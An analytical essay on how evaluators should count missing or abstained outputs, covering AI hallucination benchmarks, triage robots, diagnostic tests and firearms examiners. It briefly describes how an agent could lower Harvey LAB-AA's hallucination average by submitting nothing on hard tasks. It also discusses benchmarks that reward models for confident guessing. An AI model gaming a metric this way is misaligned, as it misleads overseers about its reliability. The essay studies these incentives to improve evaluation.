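Some newer scores still exclude tasks on which the system gives no answer. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives an empty submission zero on its main measures but leaves it out of the average number of hallucinations per task. An agent could lower that average by submitting nothing on the tasks where it was most likely to invent facts, although its main score would be lower if it could have completed any of them.

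Artificial Analysis also gives different instructions for different kinds of work. In its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, it encourages models to admit ignorance, whereas in the legal test it tells agents not to abandon a task merely "to escape difficulty". The reason, according to the announcement of the knowledge test (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025), is that models should never make up facts, but an attempt that might fail can still be useful in work such as programming.

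### The argument that silence is safe

People who judge a system by its wrong-output rate are relying on an argument like this one:

1. Only a wrong output can mislead anyone.
2. A case with no output is no worse off than it would have been without the system.
3. A system is unsafe only if its outputs cause harm.
4. The fewer outputs a system produces, the fewer can be wrong, so answering less makes it safer, and a silent system is the safest of all.

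A blank can mislead people if they read it as a finding. An empty field beside "severe bleeding" looks much like a report that there is none. Software can make the same mistake. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first for hallucination rate, at 0%, although the company had measured 48% at launch. The page's data on accuracy and hallucination rates had no entry for that model, so the software had probably treated a missing value as zero. A blank avoids this mistake only if the person or software receiving it can tell "not assessed" from "nothing found".

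The claim that an unanswered case is no worse off assumes that nobody changes their plans because of the system. Suppose a commander sends most medics to the western half of a battlefield because robots are covering the eastern half. A casualty in the east whom the robots fail to assess is worse off than if there had been no robots. Even if the medics stay where they are, the casualty may lose time while everyone waits for a report. How much harm this does depends on the fallback for cases the system doesn't answer.

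A patient can have the same outcome whether a system gives a wrong answer or none. Counting only the harm caused by outputs leaves out the second case, though it may make sense when deciding whether to blame the manufacturer. Suppose five of 20 casualties are bleeding severely. One system labels all 20 "no severe bleeding", so its wrong-output rate is 25%. Another reports nothing, so its rate is 0%. If medics go only to people flagged as bleeding, both systems leave the same five without help. The second system is safer only if medics check the casualties without a label.

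Answering less often reduces the number of errors, but it doesn't make the remaining answers trustworthy. MiniCPM5-1B gave very few wrong answers, yet the answers it did give were more likely to be wrong than right. Giving fewer answers helps the people who receive them only if the system withholds wrong answers more often than correct ones.

For the cheque readers that Chow studied, giving no answer was safer than giving a doubtful one. Rejected characters were clearly marked and went to a second scan or a person, and a delay was less harmful than a payment for the wrong amount. However, a machine that rejected every cheque would leave all the work to the clerks.

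Counting every blank as an error makes silence look worthless, even though it is sometimes useful. Declining is the best available response when a customer asks for something the rules forbid or a video shows too little to judge. Even an avoidable blank can help if it prompts a medic to go and look.

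## Which cases belong in the denominator

Evaluators must decide whether a case counts before they can score a missing answer. Team Chiron's attempt rate of 95% comes from two courses. The team also entered a third course, a simulated airplane crash, but excluded it from the analysis because hardware failed before the robots set off. Rusiecki and colleagues describe the 95% as a share of "the cases requiring assessment", although the casualties at the crash site also required assessment.

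Rusiecki and colleagues don't give the number of casualties there. If there were ten, about as many as on each of the other courses, and the robots delivered nothing for any of them, that would add 90 blank cases. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, the robots may have recorded something before or after the failure. With those cases added, the rates for the system with the Bayesian network would change as follows.

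| Rate | Two courses (180 cases) | With 90 assumed blanks (270 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 95% | 63% |
| Accuracy among attempts | 56% | 56% |
| Overall correct rate | 53% | 36% |
| Wrong-output rate | 42% | 28% |

The attempt rate falls by a third, while the wrong-output rate looks better because of robots that never set off.

Whether the team was right to leave the mission out depends on the question. The paper is mainly about whether the network improves on the detectors alone. A run in which neither version received data can't show that, and adding 90 blanks to both would still leave the network with 3.84 times as many correct outputs. But a rescue service thinking of buying the robots wants to know how many casualties will get a correct assessment, and a breakdown before the start is as bad for them as any other. One breakdown in three missions is also far too little data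 to estimate how often breakdowns would happen, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%.

The team kept the two scenarios in which the system "achieved stable deployment". If developers select test runs by whether the system worked, the attempt rate will look better than it was.

### Whose failure is a blank?

A system may give no answer for several reasons, and an evaluator may reasonably count some of these cases against one part of the system but not another. This table separates the diagnostic software, which turns a picture or a recording into a label, from the complete robot.

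| Kind of no output | Example | Counts against the software? | Counts against the complete robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The software withholds a doubtful label | Yes | Yes |
| Unusable input | Dust hides the casualty | Yes, if its makers intended it for dusty places | Yes, if dust is normal where the robot will work |
| Sensor or software failure | The camera cuts out, or a program crashes | Only if its own code failed | Yes |
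| Patient never reached | The robots don't find the casualty | No | Yes |
| Unreadable format | The answer is a paragraph where the form needs a label | Yes, unless the evaluator's own program misread it | Yes, with the same exception |
| Late result | The label arrives after the medics have left | Only if the software caused the delay | Yes |

The groups that built Chiron's detectors supplied software to label what the sensors recorded. If the camera failed, the software had nothing to assess, so its developers could fairly leave that case out of the denominator. A test of the complete robot has to include it, because the medic gets an empty field whether the camera failed or the software gave no answer.

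Most of the remaining doubtful cases can be settled by considering the system's intended use. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) cites a European Medicines Agency rule that a confirmatory trial must test the people who would receive the test in practice. The same principle works for robots. A detector designed for well-lit hospital rooms need not cope with dust. Chiron's robots were meant for disaster sites, where dust and debris are expected, so the denominator should include a casualty hidden by dust, though not a volunteer who went home before the run started.

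The intended use has to be described before the test. Otherwise a developer can look at the failures and find a reason why each one fell outside it.

Stahlmann and colleagues also separate blanks by whether they carry information. A missing result was never recorded. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that was carried out but gave an invalid outcome, for instance because the image was too poor. An intermediate result is a valid measurement between clearly positive and clearly negative. If a test failed for a reason unrelated to the patient's condition, the doctor can usually repeat it. An evaluator could then count the second result, provided that users would also have the time and equipment to repeat the test.

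The scoring scheme in Chiron's contest gave half credit for late correct reports of the two most urgent findings. A correct label for severe bleeding or respiratory distress earned four points in the first half of a run and two points afterwards. The other seven findings earned the same at any time. The count of 96 correct outputs does not account for timing, so it includes any correct report of severe bleeding that came in the last minute of a half-hour run.

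Format problems are common with language models, which can answer a yes-or-no question with an essay. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT whether adnexal masses, which are growths in or near the ovaries, were benign or malignant, and prescribed a format for the answer. Two members of the team read every response and coded it as inconclusive if it did not explicitly choose one of the two. This groups refusals, hedges and badly formatted answers together, which is fine for a doctor who needs a verdict but unhelpful for a developer who wants to fix the problem. Using human readers did avoid one way of miscounting answers as inconclusive, since a program that searched for the exact word "malignant" might have missed a clear answer that used "cancerous".

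### The table with a third row

Medical researchers usually describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it labels sick, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it labels healthy. The traditional table used to calculate these numbers has one row for positive results and one for negative results, so tests that give no result need a third row.

Soccio and colleagues compared ChatGPT with several existing methods, including the Simple Rules, a checklist of five ultrasound features that suggest cancer and five that suggest a benign growth. An expert applied the checklist to 300 masses before surgery, and laboratory examination of the removed tissue later gave the true diagnosis. The checklist gave no verdict for 74 of the masses.

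| Verdict of the Simple Rules | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 83 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false positives, FP) |
| No verdict | 51 (M) | 23 (B) |
| Benign | 21 (false negatives, FN) | 117 (true negatives, TN) |
| All | 155 | 145 |

Researchers have four common ways of dealing with the middle row.

| Treatment of blanks | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | TP / (TP + FN) = 83/104 = 80% | TN / (TN + FP) = 117/122 = 96% |
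| Count them as "malignant" | (TP + M) / (TP + FN + M) = 134/155 = 86% | TN / (TN + FP + B) = 117/145 = 81% |
| Count them as "benign" | TP / (TP + FN + M) = 83/155 = 54% | (TN + B) / (TN + FP + B) = 140/145 = 97% |
| Count them as wrong | TP / (TP + FN + M) = 83/155 = 54% | TN / (TN + FP + B) = 117/145 = 81% |

The last method, called "intention to diagnose", counts an inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient is sick and as a false positive if the patient is healthy. The name is modeled on "intention to treat", the practice in drug trials of counting every patient assigned to a drug, even those who never took it.

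Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, proposed the method for heart scans. They studied CT angiography, which uses X-rays to look for narrowed arteries. Calcium deposits can make parts of the image unreadable, as Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. Schuetz and colleagues found 120 suitable studies, but could calculate accuracy with and without the unreadable scans for only 26, which covered 2,298 patients. Sensitivity was 98.2% with those scans excluded and 92.7% under intention to diagnose. The positive likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds that the patient is ill, fell more sharply, from 9.1 to 4.4.

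### Does intention to diagnose make tests look too bad?

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) argues that excluding cases with no result can give the right sensitivity, which is the share of sick people whose disease the test detects. One of its examples is a urine sample that someone contaminates by accident. If this happens to one sample in ten, regardless of who is ill, excluding the spoiled samples gives the right sensitivity, while counting them as errors gives one that is too low. The argument still works if blanks are more common among healthy people than among sick ones, as long as, within each group, a blank has nothing to do with what the result would have been.

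When Ma and colleagues simulated studies with 10% of results missing, excluding the blanks gave nearly correct values, whereas intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity and specificity by about 12% each. They also reanalysed the 26 heart-scan studies with a statistical model that treats blanks as missing data, and estimated specificity at 87.5%, compared with 76.2% under intention to diagnose.

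This is largely a disagreement about what to measure. Among sick patients,

intention-to-diagnose sensitivity = share with a result × sensitivity among those results

For the Simple Rules, that is 104/155 × 83/104 = 83/155. The same identity links the three measures of an AI system. Ma and colleagues are estimating how good a test is when it works. Schuetz and colleagues wanted to know how often a patient who takes the test gets a correct result, and the patient with the spoiled sample didn't get one. The lower number is an underestimate only of what Ma and colleagues are estimating.

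Excluding blanks assumes that they are unrelated to the answer, as when a sample is contaminated. That assumption is also doubtful for abstentions, because a system that abstains when its confidence is low does so on the hard cases. Accuracy measured on the easy cases that remain doesn't apply to the patients the system will be used on. Stahlmann and colleagues make the same point about intermediate results, which often come from people whose disease has not fully developed.

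Intention to diagnose is flawed when researchers extend it to the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right. The Simple Rules labelled 88 masses malignant, 83 of them correctly, which gives a predictive value of 94%. Intention to diagnose counts the 23 benign masses without a verdict as false positives, and the value drops to 75% (83 of 111). But nobody received those 23 positive results, so a patient in the study whose mass the checklist had labelled malignant would have needed the 94% figure.

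The method is also easy to misapply. In *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions*, Basiri, Sharifnezhad and colleagues (2024) compared needle biopsies of the lung with the results of later surgery in 94 patients. Their percentages fit a total of 96 patients, 61 sick and 35 healthy. They apparently counted each of two unusable specimens twice, once as a false negative and once as a false positive. Each specimen should be counted only once, in the sick or healthy group according to the patient's surgical result.

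The two specimens make little difference, but how the 94 patients were selected could matter much more. The study covered 1,317 biopsies, of which 155 (12%) gave no diagnosis. Basiri and colleagues could calculate accuracy only for patients with surgical results, and doctors sent patients to surgery when the biopsy had left doubt. A case without a reference judgement cannot be included in any rate in the count table, whatever rule is used to score blanks.

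The number of blanks also depends on the equipment. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a 2024 meta-analysis, includes 14 studies with older scanners, which produced most of the unreadable heart scans. The analysis counted those scans as failures, which lowered the method's overall accuracy. A hospital with a modern scanner should expect fewer blanks, but it can adjust for this only if the researchers report the number of blanks separately.

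According to Stahlmann and colleagues, researchers following STARD, a checklist for publishing studies of diagnostic accuracy, should show missing and inconclusive results openly and describe how they handled them. STARD does not specify which way of handling them is right. STARD-AI extended the checklist in 2025 to tests that use artificial intelligence. Pavlou and colleagues go further and recommend the three-row table together with intention to diagnose.

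Stahlmann and colleagues cite a survey of diagnostic studies from systematic reviews published between 2005 and 2011. Only a third of the studies adequately reported how often inconclusive results occurred and how the researchers handled them. Among studies of CT heart scans, 40% left inconclusive results out of the analysis.

### ChatGPT and the ovarian masses

Soccio and colleagues published their results under both counts, so readers can see how much the choice matters. They tested GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025. An expert described each mass in standard terms, and the model received this description as text instead of the ultrasound images. Version A of the prompt gave the shape, the size and the amount of blood flow. Version B added the blood level of CA125, a protein that is often raised in ovarian cancer. They compared GPT-5 with the expert's own judgement and with ADNEX, a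 statistical model that estimates the risk of cancer.

| Method | No verdict | Accuracy with blanks excluded | Accuracy with blanks counted as wrong | Wrong verdicts, share of all masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Simple Rules | 74 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| ChatGPT A | 27 | 80.6% | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT B | 13 | 78.0% | 74.7% | 21.0% |
| ADNEX | 0 | 74.7% | 74.7% | 25.3% |

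The Simple Rules checklist ranks first if the denominator leaves out the masses it gives no verdict on, and last if it includes them. Its verdicts are rarely wrong, but it gives none for a quarter of the masses. It is a good first step in a clinic where an expert can examine that quarter. Without an expert, those patients get no answer, so the lower accuracy, which includes them, is more relevant.

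The ranking of the two versions of ChatGPT also reverses when the denominator changes. Version B gave a verdict on 14 more masses than version A, and in total it had four more right verdicts and ten more wrong ones. That is worse than tossing a coin, yet it raised the accuracy from 73.3% to 74.7% when blanks counted as wrong. Under that count, a guess can't lower the accuracy, because a blank already counts as an error. The difference between the versions is small enough to be chance, but the example shows how intention to diagnose can reward a system for answering when it shouldn't.

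Another possible denominator is the 339 examinations the team started with. The team excluded 39 of them because the CA125 blood test was missing. Version A of the prompt doesn't use CA125, so it could have handled those patients. Version B does, so for that version they are unusable inputs. If a hospital meant to use version B for every patient awaiting surgery, the 39 would count as cases it didn't attempt, and version B's attempt rate would be 85% instead of 96%.

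Excluding cases can hide wrong answers as well as missing ones. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's agreement with a standard checking program fell from 65.5% to 54.5% when they counted 17 excluded patients as failures. ChatGPT had raised a serious alert for each of the 17, although the program had found no serious interaction.

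### When firearms examiners answer "inconclusive"

Most people would agree that an unreadable medical scan is a failure of some kind, but forensic scientists disagree about whether an inconclusive firearms comparison is one. An examiner compares the marks on fired cartridge cases and answers "identification" (the same gun fired them), "elimination" (different guns did) or "inconclusive".

*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 218 examiners run at Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre. Each examiner received 15 sets of cartridge cases. In five sets, all the cases came from one gun. In the other ten, the questioned case came from a different gun of the same model, with the same ammunition. The study left out the two comparisons that came back without an answer.

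| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

Baldwin and colleagues kept "inconclusive" answers in the denominator but did not count them as errors, so their raw false-positive rate was 22 out of 2,178, or 1.0%. Leaving those answers out of the denominator raises the rate to 22 out of 1,443, or 1.5%. Counting them as errors raises it to 757 out of 2,178, or 35%.

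The first argument for the 1% is that a false positive is a claim that a particular gun fired a particular cartridge, which can help to convict an innocent person. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no such claim. The professional guidelines also require that answer when the marks are insufficient, and guns don't always leave good marks (the examiners judged 2.3% of the comparison cases unusable). Some laboratories also don't allow an elimination based on fine marks alone. Some participants told the Ames team that they could not use "elimination" at all because every cartridge came from the same model of gun, so "inconclusive" was the best answer available to them.

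Critics reply that an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would have a perfect record. They also doubt that the answer is harmless. Prosecutors may present it as evidence of guilt, according to work cited in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025). At the least, a suspect whose gun did not fire the cartridge loses a chance to be cleared.

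Poor marks probably did not cause most of the inconclusive answers in the Ames study. Examiners gave that answer in 1% of the same-gun comparisons and 34% of the different-gun comparisons, although poorly marked cases were about equally common in both. The examiners' personal or official habits explain more. On the ten different-gun sets, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive", while 45 always did and so gave 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. Answering "inconclusive" also prevented few mistakes, at least in this test, since 1,421 of the 1,425 eliminations were correct.

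The 35% figure is the share of different-gun comparisons in which the examiner failed to rule the gun out, and a court should hear it described that way. It is still not a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The 1% figure is the right number for the risk that an examiner wrongly links a gun to a crime, but it is an average over examiners with very different error rates. Five of them made 20 of the 22 false identifications.

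Excluding inconclusive answers can produce an extreme error rate. Luby and Kadane reanalysed a later study of bullets, in which one group of examiners never made an elimination based on fine marks. When different guns had fired the bullets, the only definite answers this group gave were mistaken identifications. Their false-positive rate was 0.4% with inconclusive answers counted as correct and 100% with those answers excluded.

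### Dividing the blame

Luby and Kadane suggest charging examiners with only some of the inconclusive answers. Imagine eight examiners who each look at the same four items, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, the cause lies with those two people. If all eight found the same item inconclusive and no other, the cause lies with the item. To measure this, Luby and Kadane calculate how much the share of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and how much it varies between items:

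share charged to examiners = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

The share is 100% in the first imaginary case and 0% in the second. In a real fingerprint study, it was 16% for pairs of prints from different fingers. In the bullet study, it was 74% for bullets from different guns, among the examiners who made eliminations based on fine marks. Adding the charged answers to the outright errors gives what Luby and Kadane call a "failure rate".

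| Comparisons with different sources | Inconclusive counted as correct | Failure rate | Inconclusive counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |
| Bullets, examiners who made such eliminations | 0.8% | 43% | 58% |

The idea would also apply to AI systems. If several systems leave the same picture blank, the cause is probably the picture, and if only one does, it is probably the system. But examiners can agree without being right. If they all had a policy of never eliminating, they would all give the same answers, and the formula would attribute little or no failure to them. Something close to this happened with the bullet examiners who never made eliminations based on fine marks. Their failure rate was 26% by the simple formula and 99.5% by a statistical model that allows for the different items each person saw. If everybody answered "inconclusive" to everything,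 both variances would be zero and the share would be undefined, as accuracy is for a system that never answers.

The calculation also needs every examiner's answer to every item, and most studies publish only totals.

### Publishing the best and the worst case

An evaluator who can't justify any single rule can calculate the result under the most favourable and the least favourable one. Luby and Kadane trace this approach to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on diagnostic tests. With C correct outputs, N blanks and T cases in all, the overall correct rate that the system would have reached by answering everything must lie between two bounds:

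worst case = C / T

best case = (C + N) / T

The distance between the two bounds is N / T, the share of cases left blank. For sensitivity and specificity, intention to diagnose gives the worst case. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a 2019 meta-analysis of heart scans, calls its use of the method a "worst case scenario". For the Simple Rules, sensitivity is between 54% and 86%, and specificity is between 81% and 97%.

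Bounds on accuracy can settle a comparison without any agreement on how to count blanks. The expert was right about 87.3% of the 300 ovarian masses. Even if every blank had been a correct verdict, ChatGPT would have reached only 82.3% with version A and 79.0% with version B, so the expert did better on these masses however blanks are counted. The Simple Rules score 66.7% if every blank counts as wrong and 91.3% if every blank counts as correct, so whether they did better than the expert depends on how the blanks are counted.

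The bounds account for the unknown answers but not for chance, so each still needs a confidence interval. They can also be too wide to help. On the two courses that Team Chiron analysed, the system with the network had an overall correct rate between 53% and 58%. The range for the robot alone is 14% to 83%, so the published totals don't rule out that its detectors would have been correct more often than the network if the sensors had worked and the view had been clear. Adding the assumed 90 cases from the crash site would widen the network's range to 36% to 72%.

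Giving half credit for each blank puts the result in the middle of the range, which for the Ames study is a false-positive rate of 18%. There is no reason to think the middle is closer to the truth than either end, so it is better to narrow the range with evidence. When a system abstains, the evaluator can often score the answer the system withheld, so that case is no longer uncertain. Other blanks stay uncertain unless someone repeats the test.

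## What a wrong answer costs compared with no answer

A single number, the penalty weight w, can express how much harm a wrong output does compared with no output. If a correct output earns one point, no output earns zero, and a wrong output loses w points, then it takes w correct outputs to make up for one wrong one.

Scoring a blank as zero doesn't mean that a blank is harmless. It only sets the starting point for valuing the other two outcomes:

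w = (value of no output − value of a wrong output) / (value of a correct output − value of no output)

If a correct label saves a medic ten minutes compared with a blank, and a wrong label wastes twenty, then w is 2. If a blank did as much harm as a wrong label, w would be 0.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a system has a candidate answer with probability p of being right. If it gives that answer, its expected score is

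p × 1 − (1 − p) × w = p(1 + w) − w

A blank scores zero, so answering is better whenever this expression is positive, which means whenever p is greater than w/(1 + w). That value is the break-even confidence, t:

t = w / (1 + w), or equivalently w = t / (1 − t)

The last column of this table shows what happens to a system that gives 100 answers and gets 80 of them right.

| Penalty weight w | Break-even confidence t | Points for 80 right and 20 wrong |
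|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −100 |

This is Chow's 1970 rule in different notation (his t is 1 minus the t used here). Giving partial credit for blanks is equivalent to penalizing wrong outputs. If a correct output scores 1, a blank t and a wrong output 0, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −w. Half credit for a blank is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong output, which AA-Omniscience uses.

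The average score has a simple form if every score is multiplied by 1 − t, so that a correct output earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t:

average score = ((1 − t) × C − t × W) / T = attempt rate × (accuracy among attempts − t)

A system scores higher than one that never answers only if its accuracy among attempts is above t. The more cases it attempts, the larger the gain or loss. At t = 0.9, a system that is right in 80% of its attempts scores lower the more it answers. The rescaling doesn't change how systems rank at a given t, but it makes scores at different values of t hard to compare, because even a perfect system can score only 0.1 per case at t = 0.9.

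### Break-even points for the triage robot

Suppose a correct output earns one point, a wrong one loses w points, and no answer scores zero. The robot alone produced 25 correct outputs and 30 wrong ones, so it scores 25 − 30w. With the network, it produced 96 correct and 75 wrong, so it scores 96 − 75w. The robot alone scores higher than giving no answers if w is below 0.83 (25/30), and the robot with the network does if w is below 1.28 (96/75). Adding the network changes the score by 71 − 45w, which is an improvement if w is below 1.58 (71/45).

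| Penalty weight w | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | with network, robot alone, silence |
| 0.83 to 1.28 | with network, silence, robot alone |
| 1.28 to 1.58 | silence, with network, robot alone |
| Above 1.58 | silence, robot alone, with network |

The robot alone is never the best of the three. Between 1.28 and 1.58, the network improves a system that still isn't worth using.

In terms of confidence, a penalty of 1.58 is a t of 0.61. This is also the accuracy on the net extra attempts, since 71 of 116 is 61%. The two numbers have to match. If a change to a system adds some correct outputs and some wrong ones, the score rises when

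added correct − w × added wrong > 0

which is the same as

added correct / (added correct + added wrong) > t

So a higher attempt rate is worth having when the added attempts are right more often than t. The accuracy of the earlier attempts doesn't matter, nor does whether overall accuracy rises or falls. The network raised accuracy among attempts from 45% to 56%, but at w = 2 it lowered the score from −35 to −54. System A in the opening example withheld 40 answers, 15 of which were right. Releasing all 40 would cut its accuracy from 80% to 63% but raise its score if w were below 0.6.

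The figure of 1.58 is imprecise. If the 116 added labels were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 52% to 70%, which puts the break-even penalty between 1.1 and 2.3. Labels for the same casualty are related, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even so, the network is probably worth adding if the penalty for a wrong label is no larger than the credit for a correct one, and probably not worth adding if the penalty is three times the credit.

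### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models use w = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than no answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a main reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

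Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. They say later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, and the benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer rated fair despite containing a falsehood.

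Two OpenAI models show how much the penalty matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has a higher overall correct rate than GPT-5-mini. The share of questions it answered was 60.6 percentage points higher, but its share of correct answers was only 4.6 points higher, so the net extra answers were about 8% accurate. If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, any penalty above 0.08 points per wrong answer would therefore reverse the ranking. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so greater knowledge does not explain o4-mini's original lead.

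Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI benchmarks apply such penalties. One is to state the confidence target in every question, with an instruction such as "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the points for each outcome. They suggest t values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, which the Nature version uses.) The other is to do this in well-known benchmarks instead of creating additional specialised tests of hallucination, which developers can ignore.

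Stating the target also makes the grading fairer. When the penalty is hidden, a model has no information about how much caution the scoring rewards, so models that answer rarely and models that answer often will each win under different penalties. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how often it answers, so one model could be best at every setting.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These are the average scores when the question did not mention penalties:

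| Model | w = 0 | w = 0, with check | w = 1 | w = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every score when wrong answers carried no penalty and raised every score when they did, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Even without the check, stating the penalty of 1 in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

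With the rules stated, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence, because at that penalty the team replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The models also remained overconfident. Without the check, all four scored lower at penalties of 3 and 9 than a system that always abstains.

Replies to the argument mostly accept that the incentive exists but question how much it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for not abstaining, and that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them experimentally. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstention helps but objects that the model still fails the task because its picture of the world is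 incomplete. The objection is right about the user, who still doesn't have the correct birthday if a penalty makes the model withhold a false one.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal works only if models adjust to the penalty stated in the question, and several teams have found that they hardly adjust at all. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

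Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. Varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained, even when the instructions told them to use their confidence to decide. The team then decided for the models by applying the break-even rule to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the average score at penalties of 10 or more for all ten models listed. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

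Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it. Their results only partly support this. All ten models still scored below zero after the correction, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. On questions this hard, any rule that made the models answer less often would have raised their scores, however poor their confidence estimates were.

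*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most direct test of the stated target. It uses wording modelled on that of Kalai and colleagues, with 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. A higher target should make models abstain more, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by less than one point with it.

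The models were reacting to the wording, but an evaluator who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might think they had become suitably cautious about the penalty. Moon therefore also checks individual questions. A system with fixed beliefs that declines a question at t = 0.5 should also decline it at t = 0.9. One model broke this pattern on up to 40% of questions.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target. Some models partly trusted their own judgement over the probability they were given, so the score doesn't measure only their failure to apply the rule.

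The four models in the Nature study generally abstained more as t rose, so larger models may be better at this. None of these tests covers the newest models.

Training with penalties has a clearer effect than mentioning them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −w for an error. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

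However, each of these models suits roughly one penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly and did not match the specialised models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt by another team also failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets, and describes a new method for doing so.

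### When nobody knows the cost

A precise value for w is rarely available. Kalai and colleagues call it impractical to base penalties on real harms, because the harms depend on the question, the application and the users. Nobody has measured how many correct casualty labels make up for a wrong one.

An evaluator can plot each system's average score, (C − wW)/T, over a range of penalties w. The result is a straight line that starts at the overall correct rate, C/T, when w = 0 and falls by the wrong-output rate, W/T, each time w increases by 1. These two rates are enough to draw the line for each system. A system that never answers scores zero at every penalty.

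The table shows points on four such lines, as totals for the 180 cases. "Six findings" is the hand-picked version in which the detectors handle alertness instead of the network (76 correct outputs and 47 wrong ones). The best score in each row is in bold.

| w | Robot alone | With network | Six findings | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | **96** | 76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | **58.5** | 52.5 | 0 |
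| 1 | −5 | 21 | **29** | 0 |
| 1.5 | −20 | −16.5 | **5.5** | 0 |
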